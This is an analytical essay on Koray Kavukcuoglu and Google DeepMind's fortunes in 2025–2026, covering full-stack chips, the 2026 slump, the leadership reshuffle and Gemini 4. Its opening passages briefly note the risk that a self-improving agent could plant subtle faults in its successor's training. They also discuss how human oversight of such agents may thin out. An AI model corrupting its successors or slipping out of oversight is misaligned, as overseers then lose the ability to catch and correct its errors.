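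Axios warned in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) that self-improvement would make errors and misuse harder to contain. If an agent introduces a subtle fault into its successor's training, the successor may carry that fault into its own experiments.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google would never completely give up human oversight, because it was wary of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. This is his clearest known statement about loss of control, and it goes beyond what he told Kilpatrick about building safety in from the start. But the promise is loose, because a company could keep it even if its staff checked only one experiment in a thousand.

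For now, Google's engineers stay involved partly because the agents need their help. As the agents improve, that reason will weaken, and each human check will take more time relative to the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control that covers monitoring and prevention, so the company is at least treating oversight as a technical problem. Kavukcuoglu has not publicly said which experiments an agent may start without a person's approval, or what would make Google stop them. Jessica Lessin asked him that autumn when autonomous systems would arrive, but The Information's public description of the interview doesn't include his answer.

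## How he describes Google's competitive position

Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick in November 2025 that Google had spent a long time catching up in language models. He said this effort began about two and a half years earlier, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when DeepMind started to take these models more seriously and launched the Gemini project. In Wallstreetcn's translated text, he recalls telling the team that it was far from the top of the industry, did not know how to do many things, and was not yet doing its best even at the things it knew.

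Kavukcuoglu says that Google was behind, that it had caught up by November 2025, and that its advantages would last. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### How Google caught up

Kilpatrick asked whether it felt like a comeback, and recalled that when he joined Google in April 2024, AI Studio had about 30,000 users and no revenue. Kavukcuoglu then admitted that Google had been behind, which few people would dispute. The admission did him little harm by then, because Google had recovered, and a worse starting point made the recovery look better.

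Kavukcuoglu felt that Google had only just caught up with the leading group and still had a long way to go. He credited the recovery to Google's own solutions in technology, models and ways of working. He said a team that is behind has to watch and learn from its competitors, but must ultimately innovate in its own way.

The record on that point is mixed. OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to a wide public before Google had Deep Think, so in this case Google was following a competitor. But *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) points out that Google's researchers had earlier made most of the basic discoveries behind today's language models. OpenAI had built on Google's ideas too, and "copying" poorly describes a field where researchers read each other's papers and often change employers.

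On the same podcast, Pichai said Google's decision to go "AI-first" in 2016 and the investments that followed had led to this moment, according to Google's *Get an in-depth look at Gemini 3 with CEO Sundar Pichai*. Kavukcuoglu remembered putting too little into some areas, while Pichai stressed Google's early investments. Both accounts can be right, since Google could have had plenty of chips and data centres and still have neglected language models, or divided its computing power among too many of them, as Jeff Dean later recalled.

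### Chips and models designed together

Kavukcuoglu told Kilpatrick that Google has experts at every level, from data centres and chips to networks and the running of large systems. The industry calls this owning the "full stack". His teams know which hardware a model will run on when they design it, and Google has an idea of how its models will develop when it designs the next chip.

If a chip multiplies numbers in blocks of 256, a neural network layer 1,100 numbers wide fills four blocks and a small part of a fifth, leaving about 14% of the space in the five blocks unused. A designer who knows this will make the layer 1,024 or 1,280 wide instead. Across thousands of chips running for months, such savings are worth a lot of money.

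Any laboratory can do this with chips it buys from Nvidia, once it knows how they work. Google can also change the next chip. For example, if its researchers expect models to handle much longer documents, they can ask the chip designers for more memory. But chips take years to design, and Kavukcuoglu is sure that today's model architecture will eventually be replaced. A chip that suits the current architecture very well could work badly with the next one.

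Google also rents computing power to its competitors through its cloud business, so Gemini doesn't have the benefit of all that hardware to itself.

Kavukcuoglu made the same argument more boldly when Hassabis stepped back in August 2026. "We are the only company that has the full stack," he told staff in the message Pichai and Hassabis published. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips and run large clouds, so whether the claim is true depends on how good a company's own models and consumer products must be to count as part of a full stack.

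### Products that reach people everywhere

Google can put a new model in front of people who weren't looking for one. It introduced Gemini 3 in Search, the Gemini app and its developer tools on the same day, which Kavukcuoglu said was possible because the product teams had been involved since early in development. He also said that Google wanted to reach everyone in the world, and that his teams therefore worked on languages its models had handled poorly.

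A large audience gives researchers more to learn from and protects the company during a bad period. According to Pichai, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, when many observers thought Google's models had fallen behind. That is good evidence that Google can distribute a model, though not that the model is the best available.

These users are less certain to stay. Kavukcuoglu said in November 2026 that people move quickly to products that perform better. He meant this as good news for Google's latest model, but users could move just as quickly to a competitor's model if it performed better.

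### Thousands of people on one model

Kavukcuoglu recalled that in DeepMind's early days, 25 people would work on one project and sign the paper together, and outsiders told them that 25 people could not all have contributed. Kilpatrick compared this with the list of contributors to Gemini 3. Kavukcuoglu spoke of thousands of people across Europe, Asia and elsewhere, and said DeepMind had learned to organise large teams around a single goal through projects such as DQN, AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

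The benefit is that specialists in fields as different as data-centre networks and mathematics can improve the same model, but a larger group is harder to coordinate. A group of 25 contains 300 possible pairs of people, while a group of 2,500 contains more than three million. Nobody can keep track of that many working relationships, so a project this large needs managers, fixed routines and a shared main version of the model. Kavukcuoglu said Google was building a new model about every six months and updating it every month and a half.

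He rejects the idea that Google is too big to move, and thinks its size can be an advantage. But he also told Kilpatrick that the team had no perfect structure for the work and that everyone was worn out. This admission deserves some weight, since a launch interview is an odd place to mention exhaustion. It also makes it unclear how long the pace could last.

### Open and proprietary models

In May 2025, Kavukcuoglu and Kantrowitz discussed the choice between keeping AI models proprietary and releasing them openly, but no reliable account of Kavukcuoglu's answer has been published. A company that keeps its model proprietary can charge for access and hide how the model works. Releasing it openly lets developers run it on their own computers and adapt it, which can win their loyalty but also helps competitors.

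Google sells access to Gemini and also releases a family of smaller models, Gemma, for anyone to download. Pichai reported more than 900 million Gemma downloads by August 2026. This policy shows that Google sees some value in openness as long as its best models stay closed, though Kavukcuoglu's personal view may differ.

### Gemini 3 and the setbacks of 2026

The best evidence that Google had caught up is that Altman, who had no reason to flatter Google, declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Gemini 3 came out. He may have exaggerated the danger to motivate his staff, but he would hardly have done so over a weak model. The research firm SemiAnalysis, later one of Google's harshest critics, also described Gemini 3 Pro as arguably the strongest model in the world at its release, according to 博阳.

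The lead did not last. According to 肖's *谷歌AI人事动荡* (2026), Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 and then in mid-July, but missed both dates. It also postponed Gemini 4 twice. Meanwhile, it released two faster and cheaper models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but 肖 judged that neither clearly matched the best from Anthropic or OpenAI and that both trailed leading Chinese models. By early August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) stated as background that Google "struggles to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic".

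On 7 August, SemiAnalysis went much further, arguing that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had practically no chance of regaining the lead. It blamed poor use of computing power and the loss of specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Such losses could be especially damaging in coding, which suits this kind of training. In November 2025, Kavukcuoglu had estimated that Gemini 3 met the needs of 90% to 95% of developers. He gave no measurements, and in the same answer named code and agents among the areas with the most room for improvement.

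During this slump, Google still had its own chips, its products and its thousands of specialists, the same advantages Kavukcuoglu had described when Gemini 3 was new. These advantages did not keep its models in the lead for even a year.

肖 argues that the full stack was partly to blame. Each part of Google is supposed to be at the forefront of its own market, so DeepMind competes with other divisions, especially Google Cloud, for resources. A chip rented to a cloud customer can't train Gemini at the same time. SemiAnalysis thought Google Cloud had won this contest, and Pastor (2026), in *DeepMind ya no es un laboratorio frontera*, reported SemiAnalysis's conclusion that Google would win in AI even if Gemini lost. A company that sells computing power can profit from the whole industry's growth, whoever makes the best model. Kavukcuoglu's claim is narrower and harder to defend, because he expects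 the full stack to help Gemini itself.

### How Google explained the reorganisation

Pichai presented the August 2026 change of leadership mainly as a way for Hassabis to give his full attention to the future of AGI. Hassabis likewise told staff that he wanted time for the big picture. Dean left with several colleagues to found a company, and Pichai wrote that Dean was ready to try something new. But Pichai also told employees that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", without naming those areas.

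Outside accounts emphasised the competition more. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) linked the reorganisation to Google's wish to retake the lead and described new concern that DeepMind was losing its autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, highlighted the shift of power away from London and two competing explanations for why Hassabis had stepped back. 肖 thought Google had preserved Hassabis's scientific authority while taking back control of the laboratory.

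These explanations can all be true. Hassabis may well have wanted a different job, and Pichai may also have wanted a leader closer to headquarters. SemiAnalysis's inference that Dean and the others would never have left if they had believed in Gemini 4 was weaker, because senior researchers also leave to run their own companies, and Alphabet was investing in this one.

### "Back at the front" in November 2026

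By the end of November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models, and Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the company was back among the leaders. 이 (2026), in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, reported this as a return to the leading group. That is close to what he had claimed a year earlier and does not put Google first.

The fullest account of Kavukcuoglu's remarks on competition is 财联社's Chinese-language *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). He rejected speculation that Google had given up trying to beat its younger competitors, saying that being at the frontier was the top priority and that the company had never wavered on this. He also repeated that Alphabet's full stack, built over ten years, gave it an advantage others could not replace.

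That advantage is expensive to maintain. In October, Alphabet's market value fell by nearly $500 billion in one day as investors worried about its spending on AI. The company had long produced large amounts of spare cash and was now using it up.

Kavukcuoglu denied that the recovery had been sudden. He said his teams had identified what to invest in six or seven months earlier, and those investments were beginning to produce results. That would date the decisions to April or May, before he took charge and while Dean was still at Google. If he is right, the Gemini 4 models are weak evidence that the reorganisation worked. They are also an early test of his claim that the departures had not affected operations, since much of the work on them must have begun before people left.

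Competing demands for TPUs within the company were one source of the earlier trouble, and he now has more power over them. As chief AI architect as well as head of DeepMind, he helps balance those demands.

He cited Neon, a mid-priced Gemini 4 model that had set records for daily use in Antigravity and the Gemini app, as evidence of success. He declined to give user numbers or market share and said it was too early to draw conclusions. Google researchers had pinned SemiAnalysis's verdict to their desks. After Gemini regained the top of an AI leaderboard in November, they asked the firm to withdraw it.

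A model can top one leaderboard without leading the field, because some leaderboards rank models by which of two anonymous answers people prefer, while others combine the results of many tests. 财联社 still called Anthropic the front-runner, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026. Google's models are therefore competing at the front again, though Anthropic is still slightly better placed overall. SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google had almost no chance of a comeback looks badly wrong after less than four months.
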